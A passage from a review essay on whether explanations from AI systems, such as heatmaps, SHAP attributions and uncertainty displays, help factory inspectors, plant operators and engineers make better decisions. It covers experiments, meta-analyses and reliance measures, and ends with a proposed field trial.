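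Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows where something is, but not what it is. People estimating someone's age from a photograph already knew where to look, and highlighting the wrinkles did not help them decide on a number. Inspecting a crowded circuit board is different because a worker who finds a small defect, such as a missing component, can easily recognise the problem. Heatmaps should therefore suit inspection better than most of the tasks in the review.

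The review cannot confirm this directly because Müller had to leave out the studies in which people searched for a target. Those studies compared people who had both an AI and a heatmap with people who had neither. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical research, found that AI support improved results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without it, but these comparisons, too, cannot show what an explanation adds. It also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

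Müller's 68 studies include neither the Siemens nor the chocolate experiments. The review covered only real AI systems, and Müller searched the literature in February 2024, before the Siemens results appeared. Only six of the 68 studies used experts in the subject of the images, and barely half reported any statistical analysis. The review gives good reason to doubt that heatmaps help with every visual task, but it is weak evidence against the Siemens result, which came from experienced workers doing a task close to their normal job.

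The review found that in every study that combined heatmaps with information about what the AI had recognised, such as similar example pictures, people did better than with heatmaps alone. The reference picture at Siemens served a related purpose by showing what the highlighted area should look like. Both groups had it, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed. A factory that installed heatmaps without a reference picture might get a smaller benefit.

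### Highlights on a production line

In *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, Aharari (2026) proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the AI's confidence and the level of risk. The idea comes from two food-processing systems, one that checks trays of frozen seafood and one that monitors oxygen indicators on packages moving along a conveyor. When the AI's confidence is above about 90 per cent, the operator would normally see only whether the item had passed. At lower confidence, the screen would add faint highlights, and at still lower confidence or when the risk is serious, it would show measurements and the full evidence. Aharari presents two screen designs and a plan for testing them, but no results from users.

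Hiding highlights when the AI is confident would reduce clutter on a fast line, but it could remove them where they help most. In the chocolate experiment, highlights helped most when the AI was right about a fault and marked it correctly. People who received only the message still missed a third of those faults. If the AI were confident in most of these cases, hiding its highlights would lose much of that benefit. A better rule would be to hide highlights when the AI confidently passes an item and keep them whenever it reports a fault.

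A high-confidence answer can still come with a misplaced highlight. Before installing a system, engineers could test it on boards with known defects and count how often the highlight misses each kind. For the kinds it often misses, they could improve the heatmap, or show only the warning and ask the inspector to search the whole board.

Inspectors also need a rule for empty highlights. Müller and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have realised that a correct classification can come with a wrong explanation, and that users should know more about such limits. A factory could tell inspectors to search the rest of the board whenever the marked area looks sound. In the example with 207 empty highlights, spending ten extra seconds on each would add about 35 minutes per 10,000 boards. If the search reduced errors to the level found without boxes in Dresden, inspectors would catch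 about two more of the nine faults with misplaced highlights. That would be worth the time for a board in a fire alarm, but not for a cheap part whose faults a later test will catch anyway.

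## Whether explanations help with sensor data, alarms and process improvement

A worker who sees a coloured patch on a circuit board can check the board for a missing component. An alert is harder to check when the explanation is that motor current contributed 60 per cent to it. The operator can confirm that the current is high, but the cause might be a clogged mill, a heavier load or a faulty sensor. If the heatmaps at Siemens helped because they made an answer quick to check, the benefit may not carry over to trend lines and tables. The loan and house-price experiments used tables, but their participants were members of the public.

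The benefit of explanations may also depend on how much time people have to decide. Operators often have only minutes, while process engineers can test a change on a few products before applying it to the whole line.

### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

A simulator lets researchers test operators' decisions without risking a real plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms of different priorities, as well as nuisance alarms that need no response.

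Participants dealt with three faults. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly, so the operator also has to cut the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure. In the third, a temperature control fails, and the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator repairs it.

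The AI is a network of probabilities that links faults, readings, actions and consequences. It detects a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together, using this measure:

conflict = log [ P(ε₁) · P(ε₂) · … / P(ε₁, ε₂, …) ]

Each ε is an observation. The top of the fraction is how often the observations would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they would occur together according to the model. A result above zero means the combination is suspiciously rare.

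Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but both are true only 0.4 per cent of the time. The conflict is log (0.045 / 0.004), or about 2.4. The software then tries adding a possible fault. If a control fault is present 0.5 per cent of the time, and all three things occur together 0.36 per cent of the time, the conflict falls to log (0.000225 / 0.0036), or about −2.8. The fault explains the readings, so the software names it as the cause, whereas a feature attribution would only have ranked the readings.

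*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares two groups on the same simulator. Both had on-screen procedures, and one also had a box with the AI's suggestions.

| | Procedures only | Procedures and AI box |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure for each alarm | Yes | Yes |
| Warning before the alarm | No | Yes |
| Root cause of the predicted failure | No | Yes |
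| Short version of the steps to take | No | Yes |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that the AI support can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But as operators come to depend on its guidance, it may also reduce their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. An operator who follows the steps in a box has less reason to watch the tank's pressure and would be poorly prepared if the steps were wrong.

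It is unclear whether the explanation caused the improvement, because the box also added an earlier warning and steps for fixing the problem. An earlier warning gives people more time even if they never learn the cause, and people can solve a problem by following correct steps they don't understand. Testing the effect of the explanation would require another group that received the warning and the steps but not the root cause.

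The test was also easier for the AI than a real control room would be, because its developers built it for the three faults in the test. They considered a model of the whole process infeasible for the third fault, so they made a smaller one for that scenario alone. A real plant will eventually have a fault that nobody modelled, and the AI could then send the operator to the wrong equipment by presenting a wrong root cause with high confidence.

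The full experiment had 92 volunteers in four groups, which differed in whether the software ranked the alarms by priority and whether the procedures were on paper, on screen or supported by AI. On average, the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups, including the one with AI, rated theirs. *Managing the unexpected*, which also compares the four set-ups, reports that some measures of operators' behaviour help predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. A control room might use such measures to offer help when an operator is struggling, instead of always showing everyone an explanation.

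Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite two nuclear plant studies with similar results. In 2012 Hsieh and colleagues tested software that matched a plant's symptoms to the right procedure. Graduate students acting as operators decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental effort with it. In 2022 Kang and Lee found that software for guiding operators through emergencies improved response times and reduced workload in simulations. Neither study measured situation awareness, so the drawback that appeared at the formaldehyde plant could have gone undetected in both.

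### Finding out why chips fail

Engineers have also used attributions to decide which part of a production process to change. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), who also worked on the Siemens experiment, tested this at a Hitachi ABB semiconductor factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, they studied a transistor chip that goes through 200 processes. The company tests the chips only at the end, when it may be hard to tell which process damaged them.

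The data covered 1,197 batches, with 3,614 measurements for each. The outcome was yield, the share of chips that pass the final test. To protect confidential figures, the company rescaled yield so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. A model learned to predict yield from the measurements, and SHAP calculated how much each measurement contributed to each prediction.

To find the processes that mattered most, the researchers calculated

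importance of a process = Σⱼ (1/*M*) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of measurement *j* for batch *i*, and *M* is the number of batches. The formula averages each measurement's absolute SHAP values over all batches, then adds up the averages for the measurements that belong to the process. It uses absolute values because positive and negative values could cancel out. If a pressure reading raises the predicted yield by 3 in one batch and lowers it by 3 in another, its SHAP values average to zero, although it affected both predictions.

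Most processes had almost no importance. An implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, had the highest score, 4.18. An etching process, which removes material, came second with 2.30. Engineers could not adjust the measurements in these processes directly, but they suspected that the readings depended on which machine was used. The researchers therefore averaged the SHAP values for each machine. One implantation machine had an average of +2.4, and the other two had −11.4 and −13.4. The averages for the four etching machines ranged from +1.6 to −13.5.

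The company then tested the choice of machines on a new batch of 24 wafers, the thin silicon slices from which it cuts chips. It divided them into four groups of six and treated the groups identically in every other process.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

This is good evidence that the etching machine mattered. Changing the implantation machine helped much less, and added only 0.3 points when the wafers also went through the best etching machine. Implantation had ranked first in the attributions because its poor machines had handled more of the past batches. The process that mattered most in past data may therefore not be the one where a change would most improve the next batch.

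Senoner and colleagues report that the two changes reduced yield loss by 21.7 per cent. The group that received both changes scored 86.0, compared with an average of 82.1 for past batches. They used this average because a comparison with the worst machines would have exaggerated the benefit. But some very bad batches had pulled the average down. About half of the past batches scored above 85.5, so 86.0 was near the middle of the usual range. Choosing better machines should prevent bad batches, but six good wafers cannot show how many it will prevent.

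Hitachi ABB later used the method on another chip whose low yield nobody could explain. It pointed to two etching processes that the company's usual tools had missed. After engineers changed them, yield loss was 51.3 per cent lower in July–August 2020 than in February–June. The figure covers normal production rather than a single batch, but there was no unchanged line for comparison, so other changes that summer may have contributed.

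In this work, unlike in the control room, a prediction without an explanation would have been nearly useless, because knowing that a batch will have a low yield does not tell an engineer which of 200 processes to fix. The choice of method also mattered. A linear model gave weight to only one measurement, from the implantation process, so it missed the etching problem entirely. A decision tree did not identify the worst etching machine as harmful. When the researchers replaced their model with a different kind that was about as accurate, the attributions led to the same two machines.

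The study had no comparison team working on the same data without attributions, so it does not show how much the attributions sped up or improved the engineers' decisions. The engineers might also have found the bad machines by ranking every machine by the average yield of the batches it had handled, a much simpler method that a factory should try first.

The attributions did not show the physical causes. After the test, experts suggested that two implantation machines shed particles onto the wafers, and that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched them. The method also cannot find a fault that never varies. If an oven has always been too hot, the data include no cooler batches, so a model cannot learn that temperature matters.

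Kiefer, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *Speeding Up CNC Tool Manufacturing*, applied a similar method to the time that workers at a German toolmaker need to prepare grinding machines for a new product. Using past records, they project that choosing better combinations of machine and product would shorten set-ups by 6 per cent on average. A field experiment was still under way. Their estimate of the weekly saving is doubtful because it assumes that each of 375 set-ups would be 6 minutes shorter on the company's rescaled measure, but the average on that measure falls only from 28 to 26.

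### How people read explanation plots

At Hitachi ABB, researchers helped the engineers interpret the attributions, but other users may have to interpret them alone. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable predictive process monitoring*, watched eight business-process specialists interpret attributions on their own while thinking aloud. Four were also experts in software that predicts how a case will turn out from the steps taken so far. The cases involved patients with fractures and the closing of bank accounts.

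| Plot | What it showed | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | SHAP values for one case | Some people thought the order of the bars showed importance, and one thought it showed time |
| Lines | How the SHAP values changed as the case went on | Some people did not know what a "stable" feature was, or did not see the lines as a series over time |
| Combined chart | Average outcome for each value of one feature, and the number of cases | Two scales on one chart confused two people |

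Most participants understood the plots after a slow start, although some needed help. They found the bars easiest and the lines hardest. Using the bars to choose an action was harder than reading them. One participant saw that a lack of rehabilitation had a SHAP value of −0.15 and wondered whether prescribing it would change the value to +0.85. Answering that question requires a what-if tool rather than a SHAP value.

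Four participants reached the right decision by luck. They looked only at the last point on the lines because they assumed that the latest prediction must be the best. Counting only correct decisions would not have revealed this. In a plant, the same habit might lead an operator to ignore an hour of unstable readings because the latest one looks normal.

The prediction experts understood the plots more easily but were more reluctant to act on them. They pointed out that a correlation need not be a cause, and one of them would not recommend anything. The other specialists were more willing to decide, often drawing on what they knew about the subject. The experts' caution does not appear to have affected the quality of their decisions, but with eight people it would be hard to tell. Nobody worked without the plots, so the study cannot show whether the plots improved decisions.

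Several participants asked for information that attributions don't contain, such as which actions were possible, what each would cost, and how accurate the model was. The prediction experts were reasonably cautious given the evidence they had. The engineers in Lenzburg could act on similar evidence because they could test it on 24 wafers first.

### A planning dashboard that shows uncertainty

Production planners often cannot run such a test, but they can leave slack in the schedule if they know a forecast is uncertain. Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023) designed a dashboard for this in *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations*, using data from a manufacturer. It predicts how long each production step will take and marks the uncertainty as low (green), medium (orange) or high (red).

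The software runs a neural network at least 50 times for each forecast, switching off a different random part of the network each time. If the results are close together, the forecast is fairly certain. In one example, the average forecast for a cutting job was 155 minutes, but 95 per cent of the results lay between 71 and 200. A planner who saw only the average might promise the next step too early, because the range shows that a delay of 45 minutes was quite possible.

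The colours are easier to misread. They can be set by ranking the forecasts in the training data by uncertainty and marking the most uncertain quarter red. Red then means that a forecast is less certain than most, and a quarter of those forecasts would be green even if the model were poor. Mehdiyev and colleagues suggest that a later version could report how often the real duration falls within the predicted range, which would show planners whether the ranges are reliable.

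The dashboard also lets planners change an input and see a new forecast. In the paper's example, a planner assigns the cutting job to a different worker, and the predicted time falls to about 103 minutes. The planner assumes the new worker is more experienced. But if that worker usually gets simple jobs, and the data do not fully record each job's difficulty, the prediction may be lower because the worker's past jobs were easier. The planner would then schedule too little time for a hard job.

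The evaluation was a one-hour interview with a factory manager and a production manager. They quickly understood the charts, liked the written explanations, and wanted to compare similar cases. They did not make production plans with and without the uncertainty information, so the interview provides no evidence about delays or missed deadlines.

### Four factory demonstrators

XMANAI, a research project funded by the European Union, tried explainable AI at four companies. *An Explainable & Secure Artificial Intelligence platform for the manufacturing industry* (Perakis, Rodriguez and Lampathaki) describes the results.

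| Company | What the AI did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, engine plant in Valencia | Predicted which parts of a production line would limit its output | "Promising" first results and more trust in the predictions |
| Whirlpool | Forecast online sales to consumers | Users saw a meaningful improvement over the usual forecasts |
| CNH, maker of farm machinery | Detected faults in a machine tool and suggested causes | Much of the information shared in simulated breakdowns was relevant, and production managers had medium trust |
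| Unimetrik, measurement company | Predicted errors in laser scans | Experienced staff perceived a clear reduction in the most common errors |

The results for Ford and CNH are mostly about trust and relevance. At Whirlpool, the forecasts themselves improved. Better forecasts could lead to better decisions, but that improvement would come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

The closest test of explained fault predictions with maintenance workers was at CNH. Workers there had been finding the fault in a stopped machine by ruling out one part after another. The new software ranked the sensors that looked abnormal and listed likely faults. In a questionnaire, experts rated its explanations 3.83 out of 5 on average. The plant had used no AI for this job before, so any time saved could have come from the fault detection, the ranking or the explanations. Data scientists had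 grouped the faults without help from maintenance staff, which limited the accuracy of the suggestions.

The case for crediting the explanations is strongest at Unimetrik. The software predicts the scanner's error in three directions and shows which settings affect each one, so an operator can turn the laser to get a better view of a difficult surface. As at Hitachi ABB, the user needs to know what to change as well as how large the error will be. But the reported benefit is perceived rather than measured, which is weaker evidence. The company could settle whether the explanations help by scanning an object of known dimensions with and without them.

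*Explainability as the key ingredient for AI adoption in Industry 5.0 settings* (Agostinho, Dikopoulou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project would judge its effects. Each company filled in a questionnaire about the current and desired state of areas such as its products, processes and people, and a chart compared the two. This comparison can help a company plan, but it doesn't measure what the project achieved.

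Agostinho and colleagues also present a simulation in which the accuracy of an AI and the quality of its explanations affect product quality, customer satisfaction and sales. Experts choose how strongly each factor influences the others, so if they assume that better explanations raise sales, simulated sales will rise when explanations improve. The simulation produced scores such as 0.58 for customer satisfaction, but the researchers state that these illustrate the method and do not represent real performance.

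### Why there is so little evidence outside image inspection

There is therefore little evidence on whether explanations improve performance outside image inspection. The semiconductor study links attributions to measured gains in production, but it studied engineers who spent a long time on one problem. The control-room experiments measured performance under time pressure, but did not test explanations separately from the rest of the AI's help. Apak did compare alerts with and without explanations, but with only three press-line operators.

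One reason is that inspection produces far more decisions. The 48 Siemens workers made 9,600 judgements in about half an hour. In the formaldehyde experiment, each person handled three faults, each taking 15 to 18 minutes, so a group of 23 produced 69 responses. Even if an explanation raised correct responses from 80 to 90 per cent, the difference between two groups that size would probably not be statistically significant.

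Researchers could get more decisions by replaying short recordings of past alerts whose causes appear in the repair log. Forty operators judging 50 alerts each would make 2,000 decisions in an afternoon. If only half of the operators saw the signal contributions, the researchers could compare how often each group found the right cause and how often it would have sent a field operator to the wrong place. A replay would leave out the pressure of a live plant, so any explanation that helped would still need a test in a full simulator.

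## Whether explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong

In a replay of past alerts, operators can score well mainly by accepting the AI's outputs, because most of them are right. To find out whether an explanation helps people notice the AI's mistakes, researchers have to score decisions separately for right and wrong outputs, but many have measured trust or agreement instead.

### Why the usual measures can disagree

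Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 pump alerts, and a plant tries two explanations. Both make operators agree with the AI more often, but operators catch more of its 10 errors with one explanation and fewer with the other.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts followed | 81 | 86 | 81 |
| Wrong alerts followed | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement with the AI | 86% | 90% | 90% |
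| Errors caught | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 92 | 82 |

A manager who looked only at agreement would think A and B worked equally well. A trust questionnaire might not reveal the difference, since operators rarely learn which wrong alerts they accepted and could trust B as much as A. Trust can also stay the same while decisions change. Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps improved Siemens workers' decisions but barely affected their trust ratings.

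### Answers before and after the AI's advice

The share of errors caught can mislead too, because it mixes what people already knew with how they used the AI's advice. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed separating the two by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for their two measures, which in words are:

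relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose two technicians each judge whether 20 machines are faulty or sound. The AI is right about ten and wrong about ten.

| | Technician A | Technician B |
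|---|---|---|
| AI right: correct before advice | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| AI right: correct after advice | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| AI wrong: correct before advice | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AI wrong: correct after advice | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Both technicians finish with 11 correct answers, and both catch two of the AI's ten errors. But A corrects three mistakes after right advice and gives up three correct answers after wrong advice, for no net gain, while B gains three correct answers and loses none. A needs a display that is less persuasive when the AI is wrong, and B needs to learn more about the machines.

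The share of errors caught, *o* in the earlier formula, equals the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person would judge correctly alone, multiplied by relative self-reliance. For A this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and for B it is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2.

This product assumes that people never correct a mistake they share with the AI. Schemmer's measures exclude such cases, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defends the omission because a person who agreed with the AI from the start may not have relied on it. However, explanations might be especially good at exposing shared mistakes. A technician who thought a machine was faulty might see that the AI's alert depended on a disconnected sensor, and realise they had relied on the same sensor.

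Researchers also define terms for reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis identify three schools of thought about reliance, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares their labels. When a person corrects a mistake by following correct advice, one school calls it "appropriate reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Two papers that report less overreliance may therefore have measured different behaviour.

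Asking for a first answer, like other cognitive forcing designs, may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. It suits replays better than live alerts.

### What pooled studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put results from different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points.

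*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered only generative AI and reported 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, which AI agents found and read. The table gives the average effects, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

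| Comparison | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with explained AI, against person with unexplained AI | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | n/a | n/a |
| Person with explained AI, against person alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | n/a | n/a |
| Person with any AI, against person alone | n/a | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with any AI, against the better of person and AI | n/a | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

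People clearly do better with explained AI than with no AI, but the AI's predictions could account for the whole improvement. In 11 comparisons of explained with unexplained AI, covering 999 observations, Schemmer and colleagues found no clear difference. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made both comparisons in one experiment, with one group given no AI, one given predictions, and one given predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations brought no particular benefit.

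Some explanations may help or hurt even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a new dashboard's explanations could plausibly lower accuracy by about six points or raise it by about seven.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analyzed 27 articles. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of AI with and without explanations, explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

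Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, however, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple predictive models, which are common in plants. Differences between experiments could also have affected the 2024 result, so the direct comparisons by Schemmer and Haag are better evidence than either analysis.

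The person's own ability mattered much more. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (average effect 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one of the experiments, people classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

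Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. This is encouraging for experienced operators, but only on problems they can judge better than the AI. The pooled experiments also provide little direct evidence about industrial plants. Those pooled by Schemmer and colleagues included predicting reoffending, detecting deception and recognising dog breeds, and people working with AI did better on text than on tables, which are closer to sensor data.

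These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. A result near zero could therefore mean that explanations had no effect, or that they made people accept more right outputs and more wrong ones. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an experiment with separate results for wrong outputs, on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. Showing the AI's confidence helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. Explanations did not improve results overall, and they made decisions less accurate when the AI was wrong.

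### Telling people how reliable the AI is

If the AI's reasons don't reliably expose its errors, a dashboard could show people more directly when to doubt it. It could describe the AI's known weaknesses, show a probability, mark the doubtful parts of an answer or display a warning. Researchers have recently tested all four methods, but not in industrial plants.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin marks. Each assessment included a cancer score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which falls when a photograph is unlike those the AI learned from. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

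This disclosure affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but only on some measures, and it had no clear effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The examples made little difference to either. The match between trust and performance also did not improve over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses and participants could not find out which predictions had been wrong.

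The task resembles visual inspection, where a new lamp or a dirty lens could similarly distort an AI's score. An inspector who knows about this weakness can check the lighting and the lens. But Ventura and colleagues' participants were laypeople who rated predictions and made no diagnoses, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclosure would help anyone reject a wrong prediction.

A forecast such as "60 per cent risk of failure" is calibrated if about 60 of every 100 such forecasts come true. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration matters to users. They asked 150 online workers how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 others whether they would approve a loan. Deciding whether to cancel an activity is fairly similar to deciding whether to stop a machine, but these participants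 had nothing like an operator's experience.

Calibrating the probabilities changed neither people's trust nor how closely their choices followed the forecasts. The researchers then allowed for a bias described by prospect theory, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the researchers' settings, a displayed 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent, and 5 per cent feels like about 11 per cent. When the software raised high probabilities and lowered low ones to compensate, people's choices followed the forecasts more closely, but their stated trust again stayed the same.

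Following forecasts more closely means agreeing with them more, and the researchers did not test whether this led to better decisions. The correction could also backfire in a plant, because technicians who find a fault behind only 79 of every 100 alerts marked "90 per cent" would have good reason to stop believing the number.

Nizri and colleagues showed participants what happened after each forecast. People gave their lowest trust ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, so they could recognise a useless system within 20 cases. They did not noticeably distrust the uncalibrated version, whose probabilities were off by six to nine percentage points on average. Feedback may therefore help people notice a badly broken model much sooner than a slightly overconfident one.

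In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could check an answer by following its links or searching the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or colours marking uncertain words.

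| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Followed a link | 56% | No clear change | 32% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No clear change | 25% | No clear change |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them check less. None of the displays significantly affected accuracy, and people in every group accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's overconfidence was partly to blame, since an uncertainty display cannot expose an error when the model's confidence is high. The displays also differed in how the software calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

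None of the participants worked in medicine. The closest task in a plant is a technician asking a maintenance chatbot for advice, where the equivalent of following a link might be opening the repair log. A detailed uncertainty display would do harm if it looked so thorough that the technician stopped opening the log.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried live warnings with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, eight of whom had a background in the subject. The software estimated each person's trust from their ratings and from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, then compared that trust with an estimate of the chatbot's reliability. When trust was too high, it displayed a warning to verify the output because the system could make mistakes.

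A general warning that AI makes mistakes, given by itself, left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when trust was too high. People also often missed the errors. When an observer secretly introduced flaws into the chatbot's answers, the person's estimated trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases. The study was small and was not designed to test causes, so it cannot show that warnings never work, but a general warning gives people nothing specific to check.

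The prototype also shows how hard it is to automate such a warning. Its reliability estimate began at 92.5 per cent, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, so the software classified every participant as too distrustful before they had seen any answers. In a plant, a dashboard with this fault would prompt a sensibly cautious new operator to trust it more. An observer also had to report each flaw to the software, and a dashboard that could detect its own errors as well as the observer did could correct them instead.

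### Understanding and trust at sea

People who supervise autonomous ships from shore are closer to control-room operators because they watch a largely automatic system and must be ready to take over. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined 100 studies of such ships and concluded that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The effect on trust depends partly on how reliable and predictable the system is and on the operators' earlier training.

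An explanation of an unreliable system ought to reduce trust in it, but people can understand a system and still miss its errors. According to the maritime review, most guidelines for improving trust rely on subjective experience rather than tests.

The review includes the case where both the system and the operator miss a hazard. Explanations of alerts cannot help there, because there is no alert to explain. A reliability score like the one in the skin experiment might help if the dashboard always displayed it. The score could warn operators that the plant had moved into conditions the model had never seen, even when the model raised no alert.

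### What short experiments miss

Errors are much more common in most experiments than in a good industrial system. In the medical experiment, half of the answers were wrong. An operator who receives ten alerts per shift from an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time will see one wrong alert every ten shifts on average. People who seldom find an error have little reason to keep looking, so experiments may overstate how many errors operators would catch.

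Months of use could also improve people's judgement. An operator who hears what technicians found after each alert can learn, for example, that the AI is unreliable during start-up. Participants who see 15 or 20 cases in a study have little chance to discover such a pattern. But operators can only learn this way if somebody reports the findings to them, and many plants may not do so.

Operators may lose some of their skill at diagnosing faults. Suppose an operator can at first judge 80 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong correctly without help, and keeps 75 per cent of those correct answers after seeing the AI's. The operator then catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors. If a year of relying on the AI reduces the 80 per cent to 60, the operator catches only 45 per cent, but relative self-reliance is still 75 per cent and would not show the decline. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues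 caution that their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Zhang and colleagues give reasons for concern in their maritime review, including boredom during long monitoring and the difficulty of taking over after watching passively.

The model can also become less accurate as sensors wear or raw materials change, which engineers call drift. If its accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent and operators still catch half of its errors, the number of wrong outputs they accept triples, from 25 to 75 in every 1,000. An explanation might reveal the problem, for instance if an irrelevant sensor began to appear at the top of every list, or it might still look plausible. An experiment with a fixed model cannot show which is more likely.

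### A trial in working plants

A trial could settle the matter for one kind of alert by comparing two versions of a dashboard at ten plants for a year. Both versions would show the same alerts from the same model, the relevant trends and the AI's past record, but only one would include explanations. Showing the record to both groups would let the trial separate the effect of explanations from the effect of learning that the AI is usually right, which the Siemens experiment could not do.

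Operators in a control room talk to each other, so researchers should randomly assign whole crews, rather than individuals, to a dashboard with or without explanations. After six months, the crews could swap versions. If crews that started with explanations had learned something from them, that could affect the results after the swap, but the first six months would still provide a clean comparison.

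Technicians who did not know which version a crew had used would check whether each alert was right, including those operators dismissed, to count the real faults operators had ignored. They would also need to inspect a random sample of machines without alerts, to estimate how many faults both the AI and the crew had missed. Alerts about existing faults suit such a trial better than long-range failure forecasts, which are harder to verify.

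At ten alerts a day per plant, the trial would cover 36,500 alerts. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, about 1,825 of them would be wrong, or just over 900 for each version of the dashboard. This should be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of errors that operators catch. Operators might dismiss about 2,800 alerts in total, so technicians would have to make roughly five extra inspections a week at each plant.

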